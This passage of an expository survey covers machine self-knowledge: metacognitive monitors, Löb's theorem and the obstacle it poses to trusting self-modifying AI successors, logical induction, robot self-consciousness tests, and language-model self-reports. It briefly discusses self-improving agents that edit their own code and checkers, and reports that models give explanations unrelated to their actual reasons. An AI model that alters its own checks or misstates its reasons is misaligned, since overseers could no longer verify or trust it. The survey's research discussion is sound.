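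A monitor can correctly detect a problem and still misjudge how serious it is. The sophisticated version sometimes responded too mildly to large changes because its old policy still steered it away from the squares where it would have detected how much had changed.

Anderson and Perlis replied that a program can benefit from noticing that something is wrong even without a correct diagnosis. It can still stop, ask for help or try something else, as the vehicle at the fence should have done.

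They also wanted the monitor to be simple and fast, with a few general strategies, because it might otherwise get stuck in its own deliberations. If it makes no progress for too long, that also counts as a broken expectation, and the program has to postpone the goal, give up or get help. A theorem prover like SNARK could use such a limit to detect that it was making no progress, even if it couldn't tell that its lemmas were equivalent.

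A time limit stops a monitor that is too slow, but it doesn't prevent one from quickly reaching the wrong conclusion. In the design that Anderson and Perlis proposed, almost every part of the system could be retrained except the monitor. They found training the monitor "intriguing" but did not explore it in that paper. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes a learner that reduces its trust in its own learning when that learning becomes unstable, and gradually restores the trust as it stabilizes. This checks the learning, but the check still depends on the learner's own measure of stability.

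## Predicting one's own future beliefs: Löb's theorem and logical induction

The Maryland programs detected a mistake only after an expectation had failed, but a program that plans ahead has to rely on beliefs it does not have yet. When the delivery robot accepts the afternoon's parcels at nine because it will know by noon whether a door is locked, it assumes that it will have a belief about the door by then and that the belief will be right. The first assumption follows from its schedule, but the second is about its own reliability. A robot that plans a lot might benefit from making the second assumption once and for all: "Whatever I come to believe tomorrow will be right."

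People assume something like this most of the time. For a program that reasons in formal logic, it can lead to contradictions.

### The trouble with "whatever"

The operator L in Moore's logic attaches to one sentence at a time. An agent can use it to express "I believe that the door is locked", but not "Everything I believe is true". Expressing the second requires a language with a predicate that applies to the names of sentences, much as "is locked" applies to the names of doors.

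In 1963, the logician Richard Montague proved that such a predicate can produce a contradiction. Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, lists the assumptions behind the proof, which all sound reasonable:

1. If the agent knows p, then p is true.
2. The agent knows every statement of the form "If I know p, then p is true."
3. If the agent knows p and knows "if p then q", it knows q.
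4. The agent knows every theorem of arithmetic.

Arithmetic matters because numbers can encode sentences. A trick like the one that lets a program print itself then yields a sentence D that means "The agent does not know D."

Suppose D is false. Then the agent knows D, so by assumption 1, D is true. This is a contradiction, so D is true. The agent can follow the same argument, because it uses only a statement the agent knows by assumption 2, plus some arithmetic and logic. Therefore, the agent knows D. But D is true, so the agent doesn't know D.

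Montague's result is about knowledge, which is true by definition. In 1980, Richmond Thomason proved a similar result for an agent that merely believes that its beliefs are true. This version replaces "know" with "believe" throughout, drops assumption 1, and adds the assumption that an agent that believes p also believes that it believes p. The agent again concludes D, which now means "I do not believe D". It also believes that it believes D, so its beliefs contradict each other.

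According to Bolander, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in 1988 that the contradictions disappear if the assumptions cover only sentences in which "knows" or "believes" applies to a particular sentence that is written out. This allows "The agent knows Mike's telephone number" but excludes "The user believes that the system says only what it believes", which refers to anything the system might say. Ten years later, Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus allowed some general statements of this kind, as long as they are restricted to a safe set of sentences. A robot could then consistently trust all its beliefs about doors and parcels, but not its beliefs about sentences like D.

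Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, had also defended predicates against Montague's result. He showed that consistent predicate versions exist, and that operators are no safer once the language allows self-reference.

These solutions don't specify what makes the agent believe something. If "believe" means "be able to prove", even a statement about an ordinary lift can cause problems.

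### Löb's theorem

Suppose a robot accepts only statements it can prove from its axioms, which include arithmetic. Its soundness schema is the set of statements "If I can prove p, then p is true", one for each sentence p. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that if such a system can prove one of these statements, it can also prove the corresponding p. nLab's *Löb's theorem* describes this result as a generalization of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

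Raymond Smullyan turned such theorems into puzzles about people who reason about their own beliefs, as in *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves* (1986). The puzzles take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Here is a puzzle in this style about the delivery robot. An engineer has convinced the robot that it is an excellent judge of lifts, so it accepts the statement "If I ever believe that the lift is working, then it is." An islander now tells it, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then the lift is working." The robot reasons:

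> Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he told me. I will also be aware that I believe he is a knight, so I will conclude that the lift is working. And if I believe the lift is working, it is. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, the lift is working. But that is exactly what he told me, so he is a knight. Now I believe that he is a knight, so the lift is working.

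Nobody has checked the lift. The robot's confidence in its own judgement was enough to make it believe that the lift works.

A robot can't escape by avoiding the island, because arithmetic supplies a sentence that does the islander's job. In the formal proof, □p means "I can prove p". The usual systems have three properties:

- **(a)** If the robot can prove p, it can prove □p.
- **(b)** The robot can prove □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
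- **(c)** The robot can prove □p → □□p.

Assume that the robot can prove □p → p. Let S be a sentence that is equivalent to □S → p, or "If I can prove S, then p." The robot can then prove each of these lines:

1. S → (□S → p). (what S means)
2. □(S → (□S → p)). (from 1, by a)
3. □S → □(□S → p). (from 2, by b)
4. □S → (□□S → □p). (from 3, by b)
5. □S → □□S. (by c)
6. □S → □p. (from 4 and 5)
7. □S → p. (from 6 and the assumption)
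8. S. (from 7, because line 7 is what S means)
9. □S. (from 8, by a)
10. p. (from 7 and 9)

This works for any sentence p. A robot that accepted the whole soundness schema could prove that the lift is working, that it isn't, and that 0 = 1. So if the robot is consistent, it can't assert the soundness schema for its own proofs, even if all those proofs are correct.

Gödel's second theorem follows when p is "0 = 1". "If I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "I can't prove that 0 = 1", which means that the robot is consistent. If the robot can prove this, it can prove that 0 = 1.

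In Moore's logic, a robot could accept the premise "If I believe that the lift is working, then it is" and still have no opinion about the lift. A robot that reasons by proof does not have this freedom. This is true even of a slow robot, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to programs with limited time and memory.

Löb's theorem prevents the robot from proving in advance that everything it will ever prove is true. The robot can still use each proof after finding it, and it can trust its door sensor, since a sensor reading is not one of its proofs.

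### Judging a successor

A program that installs or designs another program may need this kind of advance guarantee. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied the problem because they expected AI systems to improve themselves one day. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how the first version of such a system could reason reliably about later versions.

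They called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. It means reasoning about a system without being able to predict exactly what it will do. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe its moves were aimed at winning.

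In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed how Löb's theorem gets in the way. Suppose the delivery robot takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. It could install a faster planner overnight that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. To approve the planner, the robot might reason:

1. The new planner will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
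2. If the new planner proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the new planner does will be safe.

The robot can establish the first line by reading the planner's code. But the planner has the same axioms as the robot, so the second line is part of the robot's own soundness schema. For driving down the stairs, the second line becomes "If I can prove that driving down the stairs is safe, then it is safe." If the robot could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that driving down the stairs is safe.

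The robot's later self has the same axioms, so the robot can't use this argument to approve keeping its present software either. It could check each of the new planner's proofs before letting the planner act, but it would then lose some of the benefit of the planner's speed.

One of several partial remedies is for the robot to approve only successors with weaker axioms. Call arithmetic T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the statements "If T₀ proves p, then p is true." T₂ adds the same statements about T₁, and so on. A robot that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄. After five replacements, though, the latest robot has only plain arithmetic and can't approve a successor.

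Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, built a reflection principle of the form "If p is provable, then p" into the theorem prover HOL4. They had to assume that there is a large cardinal, an infinite size so great that the standard axioms of set theory can't prove it exists. A more ambitious version required an infinite series of such assumptions.

Another remedy is to give the robot an axiom that its future versions are trustworthy. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, needed an axiom of this kind to prove that an agent could rely on its future versions. But they found it too powerful, because an agent with the axiom could also justify terrible decisions, as in the "procrastination paradox".

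Suppose the delivery robot has a parcel with no deadline. Each day it may take any action, provided it can prove that it will eventually deliver the parcel. On Monday it reasons, "Tomorrow I will again do only what I can prove will get the parcel delivered. My proofs are always right, so the parcel will be delivered, and I can leave it for today." It reasons the same way every day after that, so it never delivers the parcel.

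*A simple model of the Löbstacle* sums up the dilemma: the strongest remedies lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination.

A comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggests that the robot could instead check only that its successor will act on proofs and will pass this restriction on to its own successors. The robot would not have to claim that the proofs are right, but it would have no guarantee that the successor's actions are safe. As the comment acknowledges, the successors could also never improve their basic logic.

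*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* disputes that the obstacle is real, arguing that an agent can rely on a belief about how its symbols correspond to the world without adding any axioms. A commenter objected that the original proofs still apply unless this belief changes how the agent reasons or acts, and that the post did not explain how it would.

The obstacle also affects logics that were not designed for reasoning about successors. Ahrenbach (2024) shows in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that it arises in the most popular logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and philosophers use to model rational agents. He proposes two alternatives that avoid it.

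### Expecting to change one's mind

The robot might do better with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. The proof above combines several statements, and if the robot is slightly unsure of each, its doubts add up. By line 7, it might have shown only "If I am 99.9 percent sure of S, then p", while S means "If I am 99 percent sure of S, then p." That is not enough to prove S, so the proof stops.

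The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had proposed a principle of self-trust for probabilities in 1984:

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = x) = x

If you learned that you would later give A a probability of 70 percent, you should give it 70 percent now. So your present probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might have later, each weighted by how likely you are to have it.

For example, at nine o'clock the delivery robot assigns a 60 percent probability to the door being locked. At eleven it will check the door with a sensor that is right 90 percent of the time.

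| Sensor reading | Chance of this reading | Robot's probability afterwards that the door is locked |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 93 percent |
| Unlocked | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42 | 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 14 percent |

The weighted average is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60, the same as the robot's present probability. The robot is sure that its estimate will change, but it can't tell in which direction. If it expected to end up at 80 percent on average, it would already have a reason to raise its estimate.

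The principle fails if you expect to forget something. Suppose the robot deletes its records of phone calls after a week. Today it is certain that Ben phoned this morning. In a month, it will know only roughly how often Ben phones, and will put the chance that he phoned on this date at 30 percent. The robot can predict this now, but the prediction gives it no reason to be less certain today that Ben phoned.

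It also fails if you expect to reason badly. Someone who plans to drink at a party may predict that by midnight they will be sure they can drive home safely, but they should not conclude that they will be able to. Similarly, if a robot learns that a bug in tonight's software update will make it believe every door is open, it should not conclude that every door will be open.

A sensible version of the principle therefore applies only if your later self will have all the evidence you have now and will reason well from it. To apply it, a robot needs to know something about its own memory and sensors. McCarthy's robot, for example, knows that it might not notice a low battery.

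### Beliefs as prices

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already worked out every logical consequence of what it knows. This is another problem, even for a robot with a perfect memory.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. In probability theory, a statement can't be less probable than one that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone else is unsure until they calculate the digit.

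Predictions about one's own conclusions often involve this kind of uncertainty. The delivery robot's map and program alone may determine whether its planner will find a route through forty rooms in under an hour. The robot has both, but it doesn't know the answer until it has done the calculation.

Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI developed a method for assigning probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language and revising those probabilities day by day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The aim is to have reasonable probabilities long before the proofs arrive.

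Logical induction treats each probability as a price in a market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 percent. Traders are computer programs that choose what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. Each trader must be efficient, meaning that its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

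Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. On day 10, the other process proves the sentence. Until then the trader has risked only five dollars, and from then on it makes a certain profit of 50 cents a day. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not.

A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose there is a proof of "A or B", but not of A or B alone. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for five dollars. At least one of the sentences is true, so the shares are worth at least ten dollars.

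The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. This weakens an old requirement for rational probabilities, that nobody should be able to sell you a set of bets certain to lose you money. By that older standard, a bookmaker can exploit you just by knowing a logical fact that you don't.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet the weaker standard. Their algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders and considers more of them each day. It gives each trader limited budgets, gives less weight to traders later on the list, and combines their orders into those of one large trader. It then searches for prices at which this large trader can make at most a tiny profit.

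Such a market learns patterns before it can prove them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes much longer on each new input. After enough experience, the market will by day n give a high probability to "The output for input n will be 0, 1 or 2", even if the program would need years to finish on that input. For distant digits of π, it learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10 percent, assuming no efficient method predicts them better.

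### "My probability for this sentence is below one half"

The language can describe computer programs, including the market's algorithm, so some of the sentences in the market are about the market's own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the market learns to price these sentences accurately. For example, each day n has a sentence "On day n, the price of sentence A is between 60 and 80 cents". Eventually, the market prices that sentence close to one dollar on day n if the price of A is clearly within the range, and close to zero if it is clearly outside.

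This is introspection with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't cover prices very close to the ends of the range. That gap is what allows the market to cope with paradoxes. Consider the sentence "On day n, my probability for this sentence is below one half", where "my probability" means the market's price:

- If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true, and a share is worth a dollar.
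- If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false, and a share is worth nothing.
- If the price is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is also false, because the price is not *below* one half.

No price matches the sentence's true value. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more, they could profit whatever the price was. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out this strategy by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. For example, a trader may buy 100 × (0.50 − price) shares, which means buying one share at 49 cents, selling one at 51 cents and doing nothing at 50 cents. A continuous strategy can't switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which the trader does neither, so a stable price always exists.

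The price of the paradoxical sentence approaches 50 cents over time. If it kept falling below 49 cents, the sentence would be true on each of those days, and a trader could repeatedly buy shares worth a dollar for less than 49 cents. If it kept rising above 51 cents, a trader could profit by selling worthless shares. In the long run, the price is so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below.

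The price of the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below 80 percent" approaches 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80 percent at ten o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that you will, your probability rises above 80 percent and the claim becomes false, but if you become confident that you won't, your probability falls below 80 percent and the claim becomes true. You end up so close to 80 percent that you can't tell whether the scanner will find your probability above or below it.

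McCarthy's contrary robot could defeat any prediction because it had to turn either left or right. A probability can settle in between.

### Trusting later beliefs

The market also satisfies a version of van Fraassen's principle. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that its current price for a sentence approaches its expected price for that sentence on a chosen later day. Once the market has learned how its prices behave, it doesn't keep pricing sentences at 30 cents when their expected price next week is 70 cents.

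A second theorem is closer to "Whatever I come to believe tomorrow will be right." In simplified form:

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) > 0.95) is at least about 0.95

This holds even if the market currently assigns A a low probability. On the assumption that its later probability for A will be above 95 percent, its current probability for A would be roughly 95 percent or higher.

The exact version of van Fraassen's principle fails for paradoxical sentences. Let A be "On the later day, my probability for this sentence will be below one half." A is false if the later probability is exactly one half, so the market gives A a very low probability conditional on that, although the principle requires one half. Conditional only on the later probability being extremely close to one half, the market gives A a probability of about one half. The theorem allows for this by using a threshold that takes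 effect gradually instead of all at once.

The market avoids Löb's theorem because it never treats its later beliefs as certain to be right. Similarly, its probability that arithmetic is consistent never approaches 100 percent. It does learn to assign a high probability that any particular computation won't produce a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic.

The market's list of proved theorems only grows, so forgetting is not a problem, and the algorithm never receives a faulty update. The theorems about logical induction therefore apply in the case where van Fraassen's principle is most plausible. A robot that deletes records or has unreliable sensors would need further reasons to trust its later self.

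### Guarantees without a date

The results describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity. They don't guarantee that the market's price for any particular sentence, including one about the market itself, is accurate on any particular day.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could work out, for every provable sentence, when its price would come within any chosen distance of a dollar and stay there. The price of an unprovable sentence always settles below a dollar, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. You could then tell whether any given sentence was provable by searching for a proof while watching for a missed deadline, but no program can determine this for every sentence.

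Garrabrant and colleagues describe the logical induction algorithm's running time as "abysmal" and do not intend it for practical use. The algorithm considers every efficient trader by brute force and has no way to prioritize the questions that matter for a decision. For example, a delivery robot that needed a prediction about a lift could not make the algorithm skip questions about π.

"Logical Induction" compares its method with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. That theory considers every computable hypothesis, and no computer can carry it out exactly. Its basic idea of combining many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in practical statistics. Logical induction may or may not prove as useful, but it shows that a program can have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, and trust its future ones, without contradicting itself.

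### From proofs to track records

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the wider difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world, and the agent must reason about itself as one of the things in the world.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport later returned to the problem of successors, sketching some conditions under which agents that use probabilities would choose to keep their own way of making decisions. Armstrong had explained why Löb's obstacle does not stop such agents, but had not shown that they would make this choice. The agents in the newer work choose whatever has the best expected result, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations.

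Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes a more practical use of proofs. Like a 3-Lisp program, a system could inspect and modify itself, but each modification would need a proof. Amin thinks this idea is worth revisiting because language models and proof-checking software have improved. If a fixed program checks the proofs one at a time, the system does not have to assert the soundness schema for all its future reasoning, but it must not modify the checker.

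Some self-improving programs now work without such proofs. They are coding agents, language-model systems that write software and can edit their own code. Several create many modified versions of themselves and further develop those that score highest on programming tests, on the assumption that a good programmer will also produce good successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that these scores poorly predict how much an agent can keep improving itself, so they instead judge a version by how well its descendants perform.

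## The three-robot puzzle of 2015

Logical induction is far too slow for a real robot to use, but in July 2015 news outlets reported that a small robot had reached a simple conclusion about itself. CNN (2015) called the robot's level of self-awareness "unheard of until now".

*Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (2015), by Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, describes the experiment, which the team ran at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State with three Naos, humanoid robots 58 centimetres tall. Each robot was supposed to have taken either a placebo or a "dumbing pill", which takes away the power of speech. An experimenter tapped each robot on the head in place of giving it a pill. The team had muted two of the robots without telling them.

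The experimenter then asked, "Which pill did you receive?" Each robot tried to prove that it had not taken a dumbing pill, failed, and tried to say "I don't know". Only one made a sound, and when it heard itself, it tried the proof again and succeeded. It said, "Sorry, I know now!" and added that it could prove it had not received a dumbing pill.

### From the king's hats to the dumbing pill

The experiment is based on an old puzzle in which a king puts hats on three wise men. Each can see the others' hats but has to work out the colour of his own. The philosopher Luciano Floridi tells it with prisoners in *Consciousness, Agents and the Knowledge Game* (2005). A guard shows them three red fezzes and two blue ones, then blindfolds them and puts a red fez on each. After removing the blindfolds, he asks them in turn what colour they are wearing.

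- A doesn't know. If B and C were both wearing blue, A would know that his own fez was red, so at least one of them is wearing red.
- B has heard A and doesn't know either. If C were wearing blue, B would know that his own fez was red.
- C therefore concludes that his fez is red.

C doesn't need to see anything, because he gets all his information from the rules and the others' answers. Floridi pointed out that three computers in a network could solve the same problem, so solving it doesn't show self-awareness.

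He wanted a game that only a self-conscious player could win. He was trying to answer a question from another philosopher, Fred Dretske: how do you know that you are not a zombie?

Floridi first considered replacing the fezzes with boots, some of which crush the wearer's feet. The prisoners would know at once which kind they were wearing, but so would a robot with a pressure sensor. He then considered drinks, some of which cause deafness. A prisoner who hears the guard ask which drink he had can infer it was harmless, because otherwise he would not have heard the question. Floridi thought the robots of the time could not understand questions well enough to do this in general.

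In Floridi's final game, the clue is the player's own answer. The guard offers five tablets, two of which make people unable to speak. The first prisoner says something like "Heaven knows", hears himself, and realizes that he must have taken a harmless tablet. According to Floridi, the prisoner can do this only if he recognizes that he is the one who spoke, didn't know and took the tablet, so the winner must be self-conscious. Floridi judged only the first player, because if all three speak, the last can win just by counting voices.

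In *Meeting Floridi's challenge to artificial intelligence from the knowledge-game test for self-consciousness* (2010), Bringsjord argued that AI based on logic would be able to win this game in the foreseeable future. He later tried to show this with the Nao robots.

### The proof

The robots used a theorem prover for a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus, which can express what an agent knows, believes, intends or ought to do at a given time. Bringsjord and colleagues list the premises and leave the proof to the reader. If the robots take the pills at time t2 and first answer at time t4, the proof goes roughly like this:

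1. A robot that takes a dumbing pill says nothing afterwards. (a rule that all the robots know)
2. If I took a dumbing pill at t2, I said nothing at t4. (from 1, because t4 is later than t2)
3. **At t4, I myself said "I don't know".** (the step that needs "I")
4. I did not take a dumbing pill at t2. (from 2 and 3)

Suppose the robots are called R1, R2 and R3, and the third step is only "R3 said 'I don't know'". A robot could then prove that R3 did not take a dumbing pill, but it could not tell which pill it had taken itself unless it knew that it was R3.

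*Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* (Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, 2015) illustrates the difference with a story by the philosopher John Perry. Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, thinking that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess. Then he realized that he was that shopper. Only the thought "I am making a mess" gave him a reason to look in his own trolley.

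Philosophers call a belief of this kind *de se*, meaning that it is about oneself as oneself. *Towards a Computable & Harnessable Model of Consciousness* compares three things that someone looking at a flower could say: that the second-tallest person in the room sees it, that the person over on the right sees it, and "I myself see a flower". All three may be about the speaker, but only the last requires the speaker to realize this.

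The logic marks *de se* beliefs with a star, a notation borrowed from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. The third step of the proof looks like this:

```
K(I, t4, happens(action(I*, S(I*, t4, "I don't know")), t4))
```

K means "knows", S means "says", and `I*` means "I myself". So the robot knows at t4 that it itself said "I don't know" at t4. The logic treats a self as a kind of agent, so the general rule in step 1 also applies to `I*`.

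Going from `I*` to a name is harder. Bringsjord and colleagues state as a theorem that an agent's belief that it itself has some property is not enough to prove that anything described in another way has that property. This is sensible, since a person with amnesia can believe "I am cold" without knowing their own name. However, it leaves a gap in the published proof, because the prover had to answer a question about R3 by name, and none of the published premises states that "I" is R3. Presumably the software made this connection elsewhere.

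A program doesn't strictly need a star. CASSIE, the talking robot from Buffalo, used an ordinary internal term for itself and a register that held this term. A name can also work if the program treats facts stated using that name as facts about itself, as when a toddler called Emma says "Emma hungry". A description is riskier, because a delivery robot that thinks of itself as "the robot nearest the lift" will confuse itself with any robot that drives past it towards the lift. Ismael and Pollock, in *So You Think You Exist?*, argue that any agent with sophisticated, general-purpose thought needs a way of referring to itself that doesn't depend on a description.

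In the formulas, the robot finally proves that it knew *at t4* that it had not taken a dumbing pill, which is odd because t4 is when it said that it didn't know. The premises assume that reasoning takes no time, so if the robot knows two facts at t4, it also knows at t4 what follows from them. In active logic, the robot would reach the conclusion a step later, so it could have been right both times.

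### What the researchers supplied

Before using physical robots, the team ran the puzzle in a simulated world. The prover did only part of the work:

| Part of the solution | Where it came from in the simulation |
|---|---|
| The rules about pills and speech | The researchers wrote them as formulas |
| "I myself said 'I don't know'" | The software added it after the first proof failed |
| The second attempt | A person typed the question again |
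| "I did not take a dumbing pill" | The theorem prover |

The second row is the most important. Bringsjord and colleagues explain that a real robot would have to hear the words, perhaps feel its "larynx" vibrate, and conclude that either it or a very good imitator had spoken. Their prover could not represent perception, so they gave the simulated robot the result. The physical robot did hear itself and tried again without being asked a second question, but the paper doesn't explain how it could tell its own voice from another Nao's.

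This makes the experiment a weak answer to Floridi. He thought that recognizing oneself as the speaker required self-consciousness, but the researchers supplied that recognition in the simulation. From there, a robot needs only elementary logic to solve the puzzle.

Still, a robot could probably recognize its own voice by fairly simple means. Its program could record when it sends a sentence to the loudspeaker and check whether the microphone picks up the same sentence at the same moment. The humanoid robot of 2026 identified its own body in a similar way, by matching its joint readings to the camera images. A robot using this method could win Floridi's final game, but it is hard to see why anyone would have to call it self-conscious. That is a problem for Floridi's test, although the method would work for other puzzles about speech.

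The two muted robots also had a clue, since they had tried to speak and heard nothing. But they had been given only the premise that a dumbing pill prevents speech, not that a robot without one will always hear itself when it tries to speak. With that extra premise, they could have worked out that they had taken dumbing pills, much as Schubert's robot worked out that nobody had phoned.

None of the robots predicted that trying to speak would settle the question. A person in their position might say "testing, testing" first, expecting that to reveal the answer. The successful Nao learned the answer as a side effect of saying that it didn't know.

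### Is it more than one puzzle?

Bringsjord and colleagues included a disclaimer that they were doing engineering, not philosophy. Bringsjord does not believe any of the robots is self-conscious. He thinks true self-consciousness requires felt experience, which he considers impossible for a machine, and he calls the robots "zombies" that engineers can build to pass tests. According to the paper, some of his co-authors may disagree. He asks whether a robot can pass a particular test instead of whether it is self-conscious.

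He told Vice that the team was making progress on "a logical and a mathematical correlate to self-consciousness". He gave the example of a self-driving car that kills someone. He thought that if investigators found that the car's system of desires led it to make a turn, replying that the car doesn't really have desires would not help much.

*Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), by the REINS research project at Utrecht, called the press reports a "gross exaggeration". The robots only had to follow some well-known patterns of reasoning and remember what they had said. REINS accepted that observing oneself is probably necessary for self-consciousness, but denied that it is sufficient and doubted that this kind of self-observation was very relevant.

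Another objection is that a program written for one puzzle may be useless for any other. Floridi had made a similar point about the deafening drink. He called programming a robot with the right answer in advance an "ad hoc and brittle trick", because the robot would win one game without being able to win others of that type.

Bringsjord replied that robots will build up a repertoire of useful abilities by passing many such tests (Hooton, 2015, *A robot has passed a self-awareness test*). His group had used the same logic for at least two other problems.

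A simulated robot called Cogito passed the mirror test, in which an animal has to discover a mark on its own body by looking in a mirror. Cogito waved left and then right, and saw another agent make the same movements at the same times. It had a rule that any agent that matches its movements twice is its reflection. Because the reflection had a red splotch on its head, Cogito concluded that it had one too and wiped it off. Scienceline's *Coding consciousness* (2019) reports that Bringsjord thought mirror tests were not enough for machines and that a suitable test should require reasoning.

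For the other, more practical problem, Bello and colleagues simulated a robot with a virus that takes over whenever the robot intends to help an injured person and makes it attack that person instead. In the first version, the robot could not stop itself, and its rules for interpreting behaviour led it to conclude that it intended both to help and to harm. In another version, the first-person term helped the robot compare what it intended with what it perceived itself doing, so it detected that its behaviour had gone wrong and foiled the hijacking.

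These examples show that the logic is not limited to pills. But the researchers wrote the important premises for each problem themselves, so the examples are poor evidence that the robot could handle a new problem. The paper on the Naos also gives no success rate. Bringsjord told Vice that the robots sometimes failed for reasons the team could not explain, even after checking all the code.

In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse proposes a much more demanding standard. A self-conscious system would need a unified point of view from which it could judge what is true or valuable and revise its judgements for good reasons. The Nao revised an answer for a good reason, but only on a question its programmers had prepared it for.

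### A robot that talks to itself

A later humanoid robot, Pepper, used its own words as a regular part of its thinking. In *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech*, Chella, Pipitone and colleagues (2020) programmed it to talk to itself while looking at fruit and cutlery on a table.

When Pepper sees an apple, its vision software produces the word "apple" and puts it in a short-term store that works like an inner ear. The program looks up the word in memory and forms the sentence "apple is a fruit". The sentence goes back into the store as new input. Pepper can do this silently or say the sentence aloud and hear it through its microphone. Since oranges are also fruit, the sentence leads Pepper to expect an orange and look for one. If it finds one, it may then think of a knife, because it has learned that fruit and cutlery often appear together.

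Pepper can describe its own actions in the same way. If it sees someone else pick up the apple, it produces sentences such as "arm is moving" and "arm holds apple". If the motion sensors in its arm show that the arm is its own, it produces "my arm is moving" and "I grasp apple".

The Nao got the one missing fact in a puzzle by hearing itself speak. Pepper's sentences keep returning as input, so each can lead to another thought or action. Pepper also uses its sensors to decide when to say "my", whereas the researchers made that decision for the robot in the 2015 simulation. But the Nao could prove its answer, while Pepper moves from one word to the next by fixed rules and learned associations.

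The system works only in this simple setting. In future work, Chella and colleagues planned to test whether inner speech makes a robot self-aware and whether people trust a robot more when they can hear its inner speech.

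## Language models predicting their own answers and finding their own errors

Pepper says "my arm" when its motion sensors register movement, because its programmers connected the two. Nobody writes such connections into a large language model. Its developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and then to give useful answers. It may acquire a self-model during training, or it may only learn how people write about themselves and about AI, and experiments are needed to find out which.

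Researchers can't test a chatbot's self-knowledge just by asking it to describe itself. Its description may come from its developers, as much of Gemini's did, or from its training text, and may still be accurate.

### The outside observer

Psychologists have the same problem with people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by in a shop picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

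*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the correct answer to every example question in a prompt was listed first. The models followed this pattern by choosing the first answer, but generally gave other reasons for their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have influenced it. If so, a stranger should give the same explanations. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, participants read a job applicant's file and judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and asked participants how each detail had affected their judgements. They also asked observers who had not seen the file how such details would affect their own judgements.

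For intelligence, the participants' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects (1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no relationship). The observers' guesses scored 0.98, so the participants' accuracy need not have come from self-knowledge. For the other three judgements, the participants scored between −0.31 and 0.14, and the observers did about as badly.

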